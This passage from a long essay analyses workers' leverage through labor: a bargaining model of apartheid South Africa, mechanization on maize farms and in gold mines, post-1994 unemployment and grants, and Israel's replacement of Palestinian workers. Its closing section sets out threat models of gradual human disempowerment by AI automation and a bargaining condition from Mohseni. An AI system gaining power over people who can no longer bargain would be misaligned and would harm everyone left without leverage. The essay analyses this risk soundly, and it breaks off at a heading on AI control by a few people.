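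| 0% | 46 | 55 | Settle |
| 50% | 53 | 55 | Settle |
| 64% | about 55 | 55 | Either |
| 90% | 58.6 | 55 | Refuse |

At 90 percent, the rulers lose only 2 percent of their income to strikes and refuse to share power. The group is as large and as angry as before, and only the amount the rulers lose from a strike has changed.

The switching point depends heavily on the other numbers. If repression costs 16 instead of 10, the rulers settle even when they need none of the group's labor, because they can never keep more than 54. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about this kind of pressure. If the rulers expect only 50 under democracy, perhaps because they doubt the new government will respect their property, they refuse to settle once about 29 percent of output no longer requires the group's labor. The guarantees in South Africa's constitution made refusal less likely by raising what whites could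 expect to keep.

The example also treats "the rulers" as one person, although in South Africa businessmen bore many of the losses while politicians made the decision. It assumes that every part of the economy is equally easy to interrupt, but the last 10 percent might include the power stations or the railways, where a strike could stop much of the other 90. It leaves out losses from foreign sanctions, sabotage and riots, including riots by people without jobs. It unrealistically keeps the income from democracy at 55 whatever happens to production. It also ignores conscience, people's fears for their children and the possibility that one side misjudges the other.

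### The pressures compared

The table lists the main pressures on white rule and the concessions that followed each one. In several cases, other pressures also contributed.

| Pressure | When it peaked | Whom it hurt most | What followed | Did it depend on the need for Black labor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes and stayaways | 1973, 1984–87, 1992 | Employers, and strikers without savings | Higher wages in 1973, legal unions in 1979, agreement on an elected constitution-making body in 1992 | Yes |
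| Skill shortages | Late 1960s and 1970s | Employers | Better jobs and the end of most job reservation | Yes, though workers withheld nothing |
| A falling white share of the population | No peak | The government, as an employer of whites | More Africans in state jobs | Partly |
| Township revolt and boycotts | 1984–86 | Black councillors, white shopkeepers and residents | Repeal of the pass laws in 1986 | Only indirectly, through workers' wages and employers' fear of strikes |
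| Armed struggle | 1988 | Guerrillas and civilians | No clear concession, but more standing for the ANC | No |
| Withdrawal of bank loans | 1985 | Borrowers, importers and the unemployed | A short break in the emergency in 1986, and a lasting reason to negotiate | No, though unrest helped to cause it |
| Trade sanctions | 1986–91 | Some exporters and their workers | No clear concession | No |
| Business contacts with the ANC | 1985–89 | The government's authority among whites | More respectable contacts with the ANC | Partly, because strikes worried executives |
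| End of the Cold War | 1988–89 | The ANC, which was losing its main backer | Independence for Namibia, and probably an earlier and broader lifting of the bans | No |

Strikes have the longest record of winning concessions, and they are the only pressure on the list that depended directly on Black labor and came shortly before an agreement about political power. By 1992, though, the government had already lifted the bans and started to negotiate. It made its February 1990 decision after most of these pressures had built up together, and historians cannot test whether it would have made the same decision if one of them had been absent.

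Lowenberg's claim that apartheid would have failed without sanctions is hard to test. The middle and late 1960s came closest to a period without much resistance or foreign pressure. The economy was growing fast, skilled workers were scarce, and the government tightened influx control while letting more Africans into semi-skilled work. This suggests that economic costs alone would not have brought Africans the vote soon. But manufacturers needed trained Africans much more by 1990, and nobody knows what would have happened in that economy with little resistance or foreign pressure.

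It is also impossible to say whether the township revolt could have succeeded if whites had not needed Black workers. Many of the young people on the barricades had no jobs, but the rent boycott lasted partly because employers feared strikes. A government that did not need Black workers might have sealed off the townships and waited.

The talks with Mandela would probably have continued even if the Soviet bloc had lasted another five years, because they began well before the Berlin Wall fell. But officials in those talks were still asking the ANC to give up majority rule. If Botha had not had a stroke, he might have gone on talking to Mandela in secret for years while keeping the ANC illegal.

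## Mechanization, unemployment and the vote in South Africa, 1970 to 2026

By the time the government lifted the ban on the ANC, employers needed far fewer unskilled Black workers than they had twenty years earlier. In a paper first presented in 1976, Knight asked whether South Africa was running out of unskilled labor or building up a "reserve army" of unemployed people in the homelands. In the optimistic view, which many predictions of gradual reform relied on, jobs would multiply until even unskilled workers were scarce, and employers would have to pay them more and train them. In the pessimistic view, jobs would grow too slowly, and more people would have to live off the overcrowded land in the homelands.

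Knight estimated that the African labor force was growing by 203,000 people a year in 1975 and would be growing by 236,000 a year in 1980. The economy had to add that many jobs every year to keep unemployment from rising. It added fewer because growth slowed after the mid-1970s and some of the largest employers of unskilled workers cut jobs. Unemployment rose, as the pessimists had predicted, but the political change still came.

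### Maize farms in the western Transvaal

Early in 1982 the economist Michael de Klerk surveyed 61 white-owned maize farms in six districts of the western Transvaal and asked the farmers how they had worked since 1968. De Klerk's *Seasons That Will Never Return* (1984) describes harvesting by hand. Teams of ten to several hundred people, most of them women, walked down the rows breaking the heads of maize off the stalks. Men then moved the threshed grain in sacks of up to 90 kilograms. A combine harvester picks and threshes the maize in one pass, and the grain runs loose into a trailer and then a silo.

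| | 1968 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Maize area harvested by combine | 25–30% | about 95% |
| Crop delivered loose instead of in sacks | 54% | nearly all |
| Crop area sprayed with weedkiller | 15% | about 95% |
| Seasonal workers in the six districts | about 105,000 | 40,000–45,000 |

Combines accounted for about 37 percent of the lost seasonal work and weedkiller for 32 percent. Another 24 percent was lost before the combines arrived, because farmers organized the hand harvest better. The sample was not random and probably included too many large farms, so it may overstate the change somewhat. De Klerk also interviewed seasonal workers from four of the farms, and most of their answers closely matched what their employers had told him.

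People from the homelands lost the most. In 1968 farmers hired about 100 outside workers for every 1,000 hectares they harvested, and by 1981 they hired fewer than 20. They gave much of the remaining work to the wives and children of their permanent laborers. These women and children lived on the farm and could not refuse low pay. *Technological change and employment in South African agriculture* (De Klerk, 1983) found that few men became unemployed as a result, but women from the homelands generally could not find other jobs.

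De Klerk gives no count of families who had to move. The number of permanent workers in the region fell only from about 30,000 in 1969 to 26,000 in 1978, and some families stayed on the farm while their younger members looked for work in town. Displacement was much worse in other regions. The Surplus People Project, a group that documented forced removals, estimated that 1.1 million people had to leave white farms between 1960 and 1983. De Klerk called mechanization "an informal, perhaps unintended, element of the relocation programme".

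Farm employment kept falling after the survey. *Agricultural Employment Crisis in South Africa* (Simbi and Aliber, 2000) reports that commercial farms cut 140,000 regular jobs between 1988 and 1998, about a fifth of the total.

### Why employers bought machines

Ministers had urged employers to mechanize in the 1960s, with little result. Prices had more effect. If a farmer borrows to buy a machine, its real cost per year is roughly:

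annual cost = price × (interest rate − inflation + yearly wear)

Suppose a machine costs R10,000 and loses a tenth of its value each year. With interest at 10 percent and inflation at 5 percent, owning it costs R1,500 a year. If inflation rises to 12 percent and interest stays the same, owning it costs R800 a year, because the farmer repays the loan in money that has lost more of its value. A farmer who could hire people to do the same work for R1,000 a year would buy the machine in the second case but not in the first. Tax breaks and subsidies have the same effect by lowering the machine's price.

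Inflation did overtake interest rates in the mid-1970s, when most of the maize farmers switched to combines. De Klerk thought this mattered more than deliberate subsidies. The government had favored farm machinery for years without persuading most of these farmers to buy combines, and it introduced a generous tax write-off only in 1977, after most of them had bought them.

De Klerk (1984), in *Mechanizing farming*, also calculated that a combine was cheaper than hand labor for any harvest above 250 tonnes. Even in 1968, only about one farm in ten harvested too little to benefit, so most farmers could have saved money by switching earlier. They seem to have switched because men were leaving for better-paid work in mines and factories, and because owners were buying or renting more land, which increased the average farm in the survey from 664 hectares to 1,155.

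In factories, job reservation also encouraged machines, as Fourie and Mariotti argue, because it made semi-skilled workers scarce.

Union wages raised the cost of employing workers instead of buying machines. If the workers in the example win a raise from R1,000 to R1,600, the machine pays for itself even at the higher real interest rate. Unions cannot explain mechanization on the maize farms, where farmers still spoke of organized labor as something yet to come. They are a more plausible cause in manufacturing after the strikes of 1973, although the same firms were responding to cheap credit and a shortage of skills too.

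### The gold mines

Stats SA's *Mining* reports that mining employment peaked at just over 760,000 people in 1987, the year of the great strike. By March 2026 it had fallen to 474,000, according to Stats SA's *Quarterly employment statistics (QES)* (2026). Xinhua's *South Africa's formal sector sheds 123,000 jobs in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the industry added 1,000 jobs in the following quarter.

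Gold mining lost more jobs than the mining industry as a whole. According to The Outlier, a South African data journalism outlet, gold mining jobs fell from 536,000 in 1988 to 94,000 in 2023, while platinum jobs more than doubled, from 85,000 to 183,000.

If machines had replaced the gold miners, each remaining miner should have produced a lot more gold.

| Year | Gold miners | Gold output | Output per miner |
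|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 530,000 | about 600 tons | 1.1 kg |
| 1992 | 424,000 | about 600 tons | 1.4 kg |
| 2012 | 142,000 | 167 tons | 1.2 kg |

From 1987 to 1992 the companies did get the same amount of gold from a fifth fewer people. Los Angeles Times' *Dip in Gold Prices Perils S. Africa Mines* describes one old mine that cut its workforce from 12,000 to 7,500 in four years. But closing the poorest shafts also raises the average, even if nobody buys a machine. After 1992 output and employment fell together, by roughly 70 percent each. (The ore was also getting harder to reach, so some gains in efficiency may not show up in the table.)

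Geology also seems to have limited mechanization in gold mines. Most South African gold lies in thin seams far underground, where miners still drill, blast and clear the rock. Mining Weekly's *Gold Processing* quotes an industry figure who calls mechanization "generally not an option" except in mines designed for it from the start. In underground coal mines, by contrast, cutting machines replaced blasting.

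The falling gold price explains much of the decline up to about 2001. Gold fell from a peak of $835 an ounce in 1980 to $381 in 1989 and $271 in 2001, while costs rose. Leger and Nicol (1992) described a scenario in which mining jobs fell from about 450,000 to 130,000. They calculated that the price would have to reach about $550 by 1995 to keep the industry near its existing size, but it stayed far below that. By 1997 the mines employed 350,000 people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Falling Prices Land Hard on S. African Gold Miners*.

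After 2001 the gold price rose several times over but jobs kept disappearing, so depth and depleted ore must have mattered more by then. Minerals Council South Africa's *Mining resilient as it adds 3,000 jobs in 2025* (2026) reports only a modest increase in gold employment despite historically high prices. A great deal of gold remains underground, and it is "exhausted" mostly in the sense that it is too expensive to reach. According to *Reflections on South Africa's Gold Mining Crisis* (2017), the deep reserves could sustain hundreds of years of mining if the returns were attractive enough.

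Miners lose about as much leverage when the owner no longer wants the work done as when a machine takes it over. As a group, the gold miners of the 1990s were about as hard to replace as they had been in 1970. But the owner of an unprofitable shaft can respond to a strike by closing it.

### Rising unemployment and stronger unions

Unemployment rose while Black unions grew from almost nothing into a national force. Both could happen at once because Black workers supplied different kinds of labor at different wages.

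The maize farms show on a small scale how the two trends were connected. While farmers still moved their crop in sacks, they needed many strong young men and had to negotiate for them in the homelands. Bulk handling and combines ended that need, and homeland communities lost the little bargaining power they had. Combine drivers gained some bargaining power. Farmers told de Klerk that they hesitated to send their workers on driving and maintenance courses because people who had taken them tended to leave. Between 1970 and 1981, real wages rose by about 150 percent for permanent workers but by no more than 20 percent for seasonal workers.

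Factories underwent a similar change on a larger scale as they came to rely on trained operators. Unemployment still weakened the unions, including during the 1987 miners' strike, but employers could not immediately replace a weaver with an untrained man from the homelands.

Employers were also replacing some Black workers with machines that other Black workers operated. In 1990 most of the people driving combines, running looms and loading trains were still Black, so Black workers remained collectively indispensable even though a growing share of them had no work. Fewer people now had leverage, and they used it to demand the vote for everyone, including those who had lost their jobs.

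### Unemployment under majority rule

South Africa since 1994 is therefore something of a test, because millions of people have had the vote without being needed at work.

Surveys around the time of the first democratic election put official unemployment at about 20 percent. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 33.7 percent, or 8.6 million people, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). Among people aged 15 to 34 it was 47.3 percent. A broader measure, which adds people who are available for work but have stopped looking, was 44.0 percent. Stats SA's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate* explains that the survey changed its methods in 2025, so small differences over time mean little, but unemployment is clearly high. Engineering News' *South Africa's official unemployment rate rises to 32.7% in first quarter* (2026) notes that the official rate has been above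 30 percent for more than five years.

Farmers continued to evict people under democracy. *Still Searching for Security* (Nkuzi Development Association and Social Surveys, 2005) estimated that owners evicted about 940,000 people from farms between 1994 and 2004, more than in the last decade of apartheid.

Workers also lost ground in pay for a while. *Macroeconomic Determinants of South Africa's Post-Apartheid Income Distribution* (Aboobaker 2022) shows that the wage share, the part of national income that goes to wages and salaries, fell from about 55 percent to 47 percent around 2000. This was surprising because the largest union federation was an ally of the governing party. Critics usually blame austerity and free trade, but Aboobaker attributes the fall to the commodity boom, in which world prices raised mining companies' profits much faster than their wage bills. The timing favors this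 explanation, because the wage share recovered after 2008 to roughly its 1994 level. In mining, though, it was still 12 percentage points lower than at the beginning of 1993.

So the wage share did fall, but only temporarily. It is a poor guide to how the unemployed were doing, since it includes executives' salaries and can stay the same while fewer people earn wages.

### Insiders and outsiders

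Jeremy Seekings and Nicoli Nattrass, in *Class, Race, and Inequality in South Africa* (2005), argue that the country's main economic division is now between people with steady jobs, including many Black workers, and the unemployed and their dependents, rather than simply between white and Black. Apartheid created this division by giving Africans poor schools, forcing them off the land and encouraging employers to use machines. In their view, the ANC's labor policies then kept it in place.

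Wage bargaining is central to their case. Unions and large employers in an industry agree on minimum wages, and the minister of labor can extend the agreement to firms that took no part in the talks. Nobody in the talks represents the people who would have worked for less. A large, mechanized factory can afford the minimum wage, but a workshop with thirty sewing machines in a former homeland perhaps cannot, and if it closes, its workers become unemployed. The large firm and the union both have reason to favor the arrangement, because the firm loses a cheaper competitor and the union keeps its wage.

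There is good evidence for part of this. The economist Jeremy Magruder found in *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms* (2012) that such agreements reduced employment in an industry by 8 to 13 percent, mostly in small firms. That loss is serious, but far too small to account for 8.6 million unemployed people. Aboobaker's figures are also mixed. The wage share in manufacturing rose by nearly 20 percentage points after 2005, as one would expect if insiders were gaining, but it fell in mining, despite that industry's famous union.

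Union members are not very secure insiders. The National Union of Mineworkers had shrunk to 187,000 members by 2018, according to *Twilight of South African gold mining fuels job crisis*, partly because a rival union had taken over in the platinum mines. Many workers also support unemployed relatives, so cutting their wages can reduce the incomes of people without jobs. COSATU also campaigned for years for a basic income grant for everyone, which suggests it did not care only about people with jobs.

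### Income without work

Seekings and Nattrass want more jobs, even low-paid ones. The anthropologist James Ferguson starts from the possibility that the jobs will not come. In *Declarations of Dependence* (2013), he points out that people used to be scarce in southern Africa. Chiefs competed for followers, and later the mines sent recruiters across the region, so even a poor young man could find a chief or employer who wanted him. By the end of the twentieth century, there were many more such men than employers wanted to hire.

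In *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), Ferguson argues that such a society has to distribute income by some means other than wages. He thinks of a cash grant as a "rightful share" of the country's wealth, which citizens can collect as part owners, just as shareholders collect dividends without working for the company.

In the 2025/26 financial year the South African government was already paying about 19 million regular cash grants, most of them for children, and a smaller temporary grant of R370 a month to roughly 8 million unemployed adults. Together the grants cost about R285 billion, or around a tenth of government spending.

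Not all of this welfare support came from the vote. The outgoing government equalized old-age pensions across the races in 1993, although by then it was about to face Black voters. The ANC introduced the child grant in 1998, but in 2002 it rejected an official committee's proposal for a small basic income for everyone. Healthy adults without children got almost nothing until the government created the temporary grant during the pandemic in 2020. The government let that grant lapse in April 2021. In July, riots that began after the jailing of former president Jacob Zuma killed more than 350 people, and within weeks the government brought the grant back. Ministers evidently had reason to worry about unemployed people even though they had no labor to withhold.

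This is the weak point in Ferguson's dividend comparison. He gives a good reason why people should receive a share, but a government also needs a reason to pay it. In Emerson's terms, a party depends on the people whose votes it needs, even if no employer depends on them. This dependence is weaker than an employer's dependence on workers, because elections come once every five years, a voter has to choose one party for every issue, and for a long time most poor South Africans who supported the ANC would not vote for any other party.

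Even so, the vote redistributed a lot of income. Aboobaker cites estimates that the bottom half of the population received 8.5 percent of national income through the state in 1993 and more than 12 percent in 2019, while taxes on the top tenth rose from 9 to 14 percent of national income. But inequality before taxes and grants got worse. The vote also extended labor law to farm and domestic workers, and it gave the unemployed a government that could not simply send them to a homeland.

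The vote did not get the unemployed work, and the settlement's property guarantees left most of the country's wealth with its existing owners. Social grants keep many people from going hungry, but they are small. In 2025 the average mining job paid R35,420 a month, about 96 times the grant for an unemployed adult.

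## Israel's replacement of Palestinian workers, 1967 to 2026

South African employers shed Black workers over decades but still needed millions of them when apartheid ended. Israel shut out most of its Palestinian workers within days in October 2023 and has since replaced them with workers recruited mainly from Asia. Labor figures show how much each side needed the other. They cannot settle whether the word apartheid fits Israel's rule over the Palestinians, which is often what people are arguing about when they compare the two countries.

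### Two unequal shares

Israel captured the West Bank and the Gaza Strip in the war of June 1967 and soon began letting Palestinians from both territories cross the old border to work. About 20,000 did so in 1970 and more than 100,000 by 1987. Leila Farsakh's *Palestinian Labor Flows to the Israeli Economy* (2002) puts the number at 115,600 in 1992. These counts exclude Palestinian citizens of Israel, who can vote there.

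Most Palestinians who commuted to work in Israel were men in unskilled jobs. In the early 1980s about half worked in construction and 20 percent in industry, with a smaller share in agriculture, according to MERIP's *New Data on Palestinian Workers in Israel* (1983). Those figures cover only people with legal jobs, and Farsakh reports that 50 to 70 percent of the commuters worked illegally until the late 1980s.

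Until then the commuters made up about a third of all employed Palestinians in the two territories and generated more than a quarter of the territories' national product. They also filled more than 40 percent of Israel's construction jobs. But Israel had about 1.65 million employed residents in 1992, so the commuters made up only about one in fifteen workers in Israel's economy.

If all the Palestinians working in Israel had stayed home for a month, Israel would have lost a fifteenth of its workers, most of them low-paid, while the territories would have lost more than a quarter of that month's income. In Emerson's terms, Israel had a large advantage. In South Africa around 1970, by contrast, Africans held 71 percent of the non-farm jobs done by Africans and whites.

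### Strikes, closures and the first foreign recruits

The first intifada, a mass uprising against Israeli rule, began in December 1987. Its underground leaders printed leaflets that named the days for general strikes, when shops closed and commuters stayed home. They were less successful at persuading people to give up Israeli jobs for good. In 1989 the army began requiring Gaza's workers to carry a magnetic card, which it denied to people it considered security risks. Activists collected thousands of the cards to keep workers from using them, but the boycott did not last because families needed the wages.

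Palestinian strikers had hoped to use their labor as leverage, but Israel then began to withhold jobs from Palestinians. From 1991 a Palestinian needed a permit, which required a request from an Israeli employer and clearance from the army. In March 1993, after a wave of stabbings, the government closed the border to Palestinians who lacked special permission, and it tightened the closure after suicide bombings in later years. It limited permits for work inside Israel to married men over 28, shortened them to two months and tied each one to a single firm. By Farsakh's count, Israel sealed the border completely on 386 days between 1993 and 2000. According to Palquest, a Palestinian reference site, Israel offered permits in exchange for an end to militia attacks.

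Closures also hurt Israeli builders and farmers, who pressed the government for workers from abroad. It issued around 10,000 permits for foreign workers in 1993, around 30,000 in 1994 and around 100,000 in 1996. Construction workers came mainly from Romania and farmworkers from Thailand. *Reforming Policies on Foreign Workers in Israel*, an OECD paper, states that Israel designed the permit scheme to replace Palestinian workers. Between 1994 and 1996, the number of foreign workers in construction tripled and the number of Palestinians halved.

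This first replacement was incomplete. The labor ministry sent most of the foreign workers to large companies and cut the number of permits for them from 90,000 in 1997 to fewer than 70,000 in 1999. Many small builders preferred Palestinians because these builders had worked for years with Hebrew-speaking subcontractors who found the workers, paid them and took them home at night. In 1998 and 1999, Palestinians again made up more than 25 percent of construction employees, compared with 18 percent for foreign workers.

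| Date | Palestinians working for Israeli employers | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 115,600 | Last full year before the general closure |
| May 1996 | At most 62,300 | Long closure after bus bombings |
| Mid-2000 | 135,000 | Fewer closures and strong demand |
| June 2001 | Under 40,000 | Second intifada |
| 2019 | 133,000 | Years of gradual return |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 172,000 | Just before the war |
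| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 25,000 | Exclusion after October 7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52,000 | Limited return |

The figures up to 2001 come from Farsakh's article, which also gives a much lower figure of 36,000 for May 1996. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Official Survey Says Unemployment in West Bank, Gaza Rises 25%* reports the 2019 count. Counts after 2019 cover only workers from the West Bank. Counts from 2019 on include jobs in Israeli settlements.

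### Exclusion after October 7, 2023

By 2022 Palestinians held 24 percent of construction jobs in Israel, according to Statista's *Israel annual share of Palestinian workers in construction industry*. After a Hamas-led attack from Gaza killed almost 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023, the Israeli government stopped admitting Palestinian workers from Gaza and nearly all of those from the West Bank. *A Sharp Deterioration in Palestinian Labor Conditions* (2026), from the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics, reports that the number of West Bank workers with official permits fell from about 127,000 to 14,000.

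Israel's farms and building sites lost many of their foreign workers at the same time. The Jerusalem Post reported that Hamas had killed 71 of them and that others had fled the country. Officials later persuaded 11,000 farmworkers to return, according to JNS's *More than 85,000 foreign workers have arrived in Israel*.

Builders asked the government for up to 100,000 Indian workers. In May 2024 the government capped foreign workers at 3.3 percent of the population, or about 336,000 people. Calcalist's *How Israel lost control of the foreign worker market* reports that the number of foreign workers with legal status rose from 109,200 in 2023 to 195,700 by 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces housing crisis due to reliance on foreign workers* puts the total, legal and illegal, at a record 250,000 by August 2026, with 26.5 percent from Thailand, 21.7 percent from India and 11.8 percent from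 China.

That month the government raised the ceiling to 3.8 percent, which allowed another 50,000 workers, including 20,000 for construction and 15,000 for a metro project (כיכר השבת's *בעקבות פניית תאגידי כוח אדם זר* (2026)).

Estimates of how many Palestinians still work for Israelis vary. The Jerusalem Post reports 20,000. شبكة راية الإعلامية's *عشرة آلاف عامل إضافي لا تعني أن سوق العمل يتعافى* (2026) reports 52,000 from the West Bank, citing the latest Palestinian survey. That is a household survey, so it probably includes people who cross without permits. In the previous quarter, about 35,000 worked in Israel and 17,600 in settlements, according to PCBS's *Labour Force Indicators in the West Bank* (2026).

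### What the replacement cost

Almost 72,000 Palestinians worked on Israeli building sites before the war, and their exclusion brought construction to a standstill at first, according to The Media Line's *Israel To Bring in 65,000 Foreign Workers To Replace Palestinians*. Construction wages rose, and families waited longer for new apartments. Employers also have to pay to house foreign workers, an expense they did not have with Palestinian commuters. Foreign workers and refugees without adequate insurance owe hospitals and clinics about 500 million shekels.

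The rest of the economy kept going. The Bank of Israel counted about 156,000 Palestinian workers before the war, equal to less than 4 percent of the 4.4 million people employed in late 2025 (Trading Economics, *Israel Jobless Rate Unchanged at 3% in October*).

In the West Bank, one employed person in five had been working for Israelis. Unemployment there rose from 13 percent to 28 percent by late 2025, and the number of unemployed people more than doubled, to 280,000. Few could find similar pay in the West Bank, where the average daily wage was 134 shekels in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 263 in Israel and the settlements. Ammon News' *Palestinian economy loses a fifth of its value over two years* covers both the West Bank and Gaza, so its figure mostly cannot separate the effect of the lost jobs from that of the destruction of Gaza.

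### Employers, security officials and ministers

Early in the war, the army and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, favored letting some West Bank workers return because they feared that mass unemployment would lead to violence, but ministers refused. The Bank of Israel made a similar argument in 2024 and recommended a mix of Palestinian and foreign workers. In July 2026 the economy minister, Nir Barkat, still opposed letting any Palestinian workers return and wanted more foreign workers, according to Israel National News' *Economy Minister* (2026).

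In 2024 the Israeli government explained the replacement by saying that "dependence on Palestinian workers increases economic instability". South African officials in the 1960s and the founders of Orania reasoned in much the same way, but neither group found a large supply of other workers.

Finance ministry officials see a serious labor shortage only in construction. They say foreigners are now working in factories and shops because of pressure from Barkat's ministry. The Histadrut, Israel's main union federation, wants employers to raise wages and hire more Israelis. A Histadrut official told Calcalist that the current policy was "simply surrender to pressure from powerful interest groups".

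Construction companies mostly want workers quickly, wherever they come from. In October 2026 the immigration authority barred private agencies from recruiting for construction in India and Sri Lanka from the start of 2027, to stop workers from moving into other kinds of work. The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign worker ban threatens to raise housing costs* reports that 60 percent of foreign construction workers are Indian and that almost all came through private agencies. Contractors had fired many of the Indians who came through the official channel because 70 percent were unskilled. Later that month the construction ministry urgently asked for 20,000 more workers through private companies (NEWSru.co.il's *Минстрой требует разрешить ввоз в Израиль еще 20 тысяч иностранных рабочих* (2026)).

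Wahbeh Badarneh, a legal adviser to an Arab workers' union in Nazareth, thinks some Israeli politicians and security officials have concluded that Palestinians are hard to replace. He says in شبكة راية الإعلامية's *بوادر أمل بعودة العمال الفلسطينيين إلى الداخل بعد تجميد استقدام الأجانب* (2026) that Israel issued about 10,000 new permits to Palestinians in six months. The surveys show only a small rise over roughly that period, from 48,000 workers in the first quarter of 2026 to 52,000 in the third.

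### Mona Younis's comparison

The sociologist Mona Younis compares the ANC with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in *Liberation and Democratization* (2000). Small elites led both national movements in the early twentieth century, and middle-class leaders dominated them from the 1940s to the 1970s. Ordinary people gained more influence during the uprisings of the 1980s. Younis thinks the ANC achieved more than the PLO largely because white settlers had built an economy that included Black workers, while Jewish settlement mostly excluded Palestinians. Before 1948, for instance, Jewish labor organizations in Palestine campaigned for Jewish employers to hire only Jews. South Africa therefore had a large working class whose unions could stop production, while the Palestinian working class stayed small and divided.

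The labor figures support this part of the argument, as does Ran Greenstein, another scholar who has compared the movements. In *Apartheid of a special type* (Africa Is a Country, 2022), he describes how unions and township groups inside South Africa reinforced the exiles. Palestinian commuters had no comparable unions in Israeli workplaces.

Israel recently added about 86,500 legal foreign workers in roughly two and a half years. At that pace, South Africa would have needed almost a century to replace the 3.3 million Africans who worked outside farming in 1970. It could have recruited faster, but it would have had to house the newcomers and pay many of them far more.

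Other writers explain the difference by population, foreign support or the strength of the state. Younis answers that these depended partly on how well each movement organized. Population is the hardest of them to explain this way. Whites were 17 percent of South Africans in 1970, while Jews were a clear majority of the people living in Israel and the Palestinian territories in the early 1990s and are about half today. More than 980,000 immigrants arrived in Israel during the 1990s, most of them from the former Soviet Union, for reasons that had little to do with the PLO. Israel therefore had enough people to fill its army, offices and most of its workplaces without Palestinians.

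The two movements also wanted different things. The ANC asked for the vote in a shared country, so a mine owner could accept its main demand and keep his mine and his workers. Since the late 1980s the PLO has mainly sought a separate state on land that many Israelis also claim. Farsakh compares the Palestinian areas to South Africa's homelands but thinks Israel's interest in them is mainly territorial rather than economic. A strike might have won Palestinians better pay or easier permits without persuading Israel to give up any land. Some of the workers were building the settlements that took up more of that land.

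Fear of Palestinian attacks gave Israel a strong reason to look for other workers, but it does not explain how Israel managed to replace the Palestinians. Attacks killed about 1,000 Israelis during the second intifada, most of them civilians. By comparison, South African police blamed guerrillas for about 130 deaths from 1976 to 1986.

Foreign support is harder to separate from what the movements did. Unrest in the townships helped drive foreign banks out of South Africa, as Younis would expect. But Israel has received billions of dollars a year in American military aid, partly for strategic and domestic reasons that no Palestinian strike could have changed.

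Changes over time within Israel are another test of Younis's theory, with mixed results. In September 1993 Israel recognized the PLO and agreed to limited Palestinian self-rule, soon after the number of commuters had reached a record. That fits the theory, but the Soviet Union had just collapsed, the PLO was short of money after the Gulf War, and Israel had already begun to close the border. In 2005 Israel withdrew its settlers and soldiers from inside Gaza, although it needed Gaza's workers much less than the West Bank's.

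## What remains of this leverage if AI replaces human labor

Israel replaced most of its Palestinian workers with other people, who can also strike or quit. Artificial intelligence (AI) could replace workers without creating a new workforce to bargain with. Several companies are trying to build systems that can do any job a person can do, using robots for physical work. If the companies succeed, rulers might no longer need anyone's labor, including that of the people who put them in power.

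### From needing people to ignoring them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies this way even if nobody stages a coup and no AI system rebels. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. A state that lives on taxes gains from a healthy, educated population, and a ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has to think before giving the order.
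3. As AI takes over the work, governments and companies lose this reason to serve people. Deliberate controls weaken too, since a strike means little to a company without workers.
4. Some institutions already reward things that harm people, and AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.
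6. People end up unable to command resources or influence decisions, perhaps permanently.

South African history fits poorly with the claim that institutions serve people because they need their labor, since the apartheid economy needed Black workers while the government served whites. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects more generally that the argument depends on how well today's institutions really serve people. Kulveit and colleagues could still be right about the danger of automation. Being indispensable did not protect Black South Africans, but it let them organize and demand protection, and full automation would remove that opportunity.

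### The oil-state analogy

A related argument, the "intelligence curse", holds that governments and companies invest in people because they get the money back as taxes or profits, or because people can threaten their hold on power. If the revenue comes from AI systems instead, a government no longer recovers the cost of a school from its graduates' taxes. Automated companies could sell mostly to one another and to the state.

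The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than more diversified economies. In 2022, the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got only 11.5 percent of its government revenue from taxes on companies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A government that got most of its money from a few AI companies would look more like Saudi Arabia's.

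Some rulers with oil money still provide for their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource revenue per person from 1995 to 2014, and each had been ruled by its own long-serving autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's spent on their people because revolt was a credible threat.

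Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per resident. *Is progress inevitable* also lists Botswana, Canada and Australia, but it overstates the case in saying that there are basically no examples of countries that became less liberal after finding resources. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, although oil did not have this effect on those that were already fairly democratic.

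But even an oil state needs people to staff its army, ministries and hospitals, and its rulers know the oil is finite. AI could do those jobs and would not run out.

### A condition for a tolerable bargain

The philosopher Aydin Mohseni has worked out how much leverage people would need. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as two sides dividing a stock of resources. Where AI remains a tool, the other side is whoever controls it. If the other side gives no weight to human welfare, people can stay as well off as they were before AI only if:

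*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

Here *x* is the share of resources people need to be that well off. The other side could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without people, so 1 − *θ* measures its dependence on them. People could destroy a fraction *γ* of its output if bargaining failed.

Suppose people need 10 percent of all resources. If the other side can produce 80 percent of its output without them, their cooperation is worth 20 percent, and a tolerable bargain is possible. If it can produce 95 percent without them, their cooperation is worth 5 percent, so to secure what they need they must also be able to destroy more than 5 percent of output. At full automation, they must be able to destroy more than 10 percent. That gets harder as production grows, because damage worth 10 units is 20 percent of an output of 50 but only 1 percent of an output of 1,000.

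Meeting the condition is also not enough, because a much stronger side may pay only what it takes to keep people working, as the mine owners did for most of the century. Growth helps people in one respect, since better technology lets them live well on a smaller share, but they will always need some land, food and energy.

### If a few people control the AI

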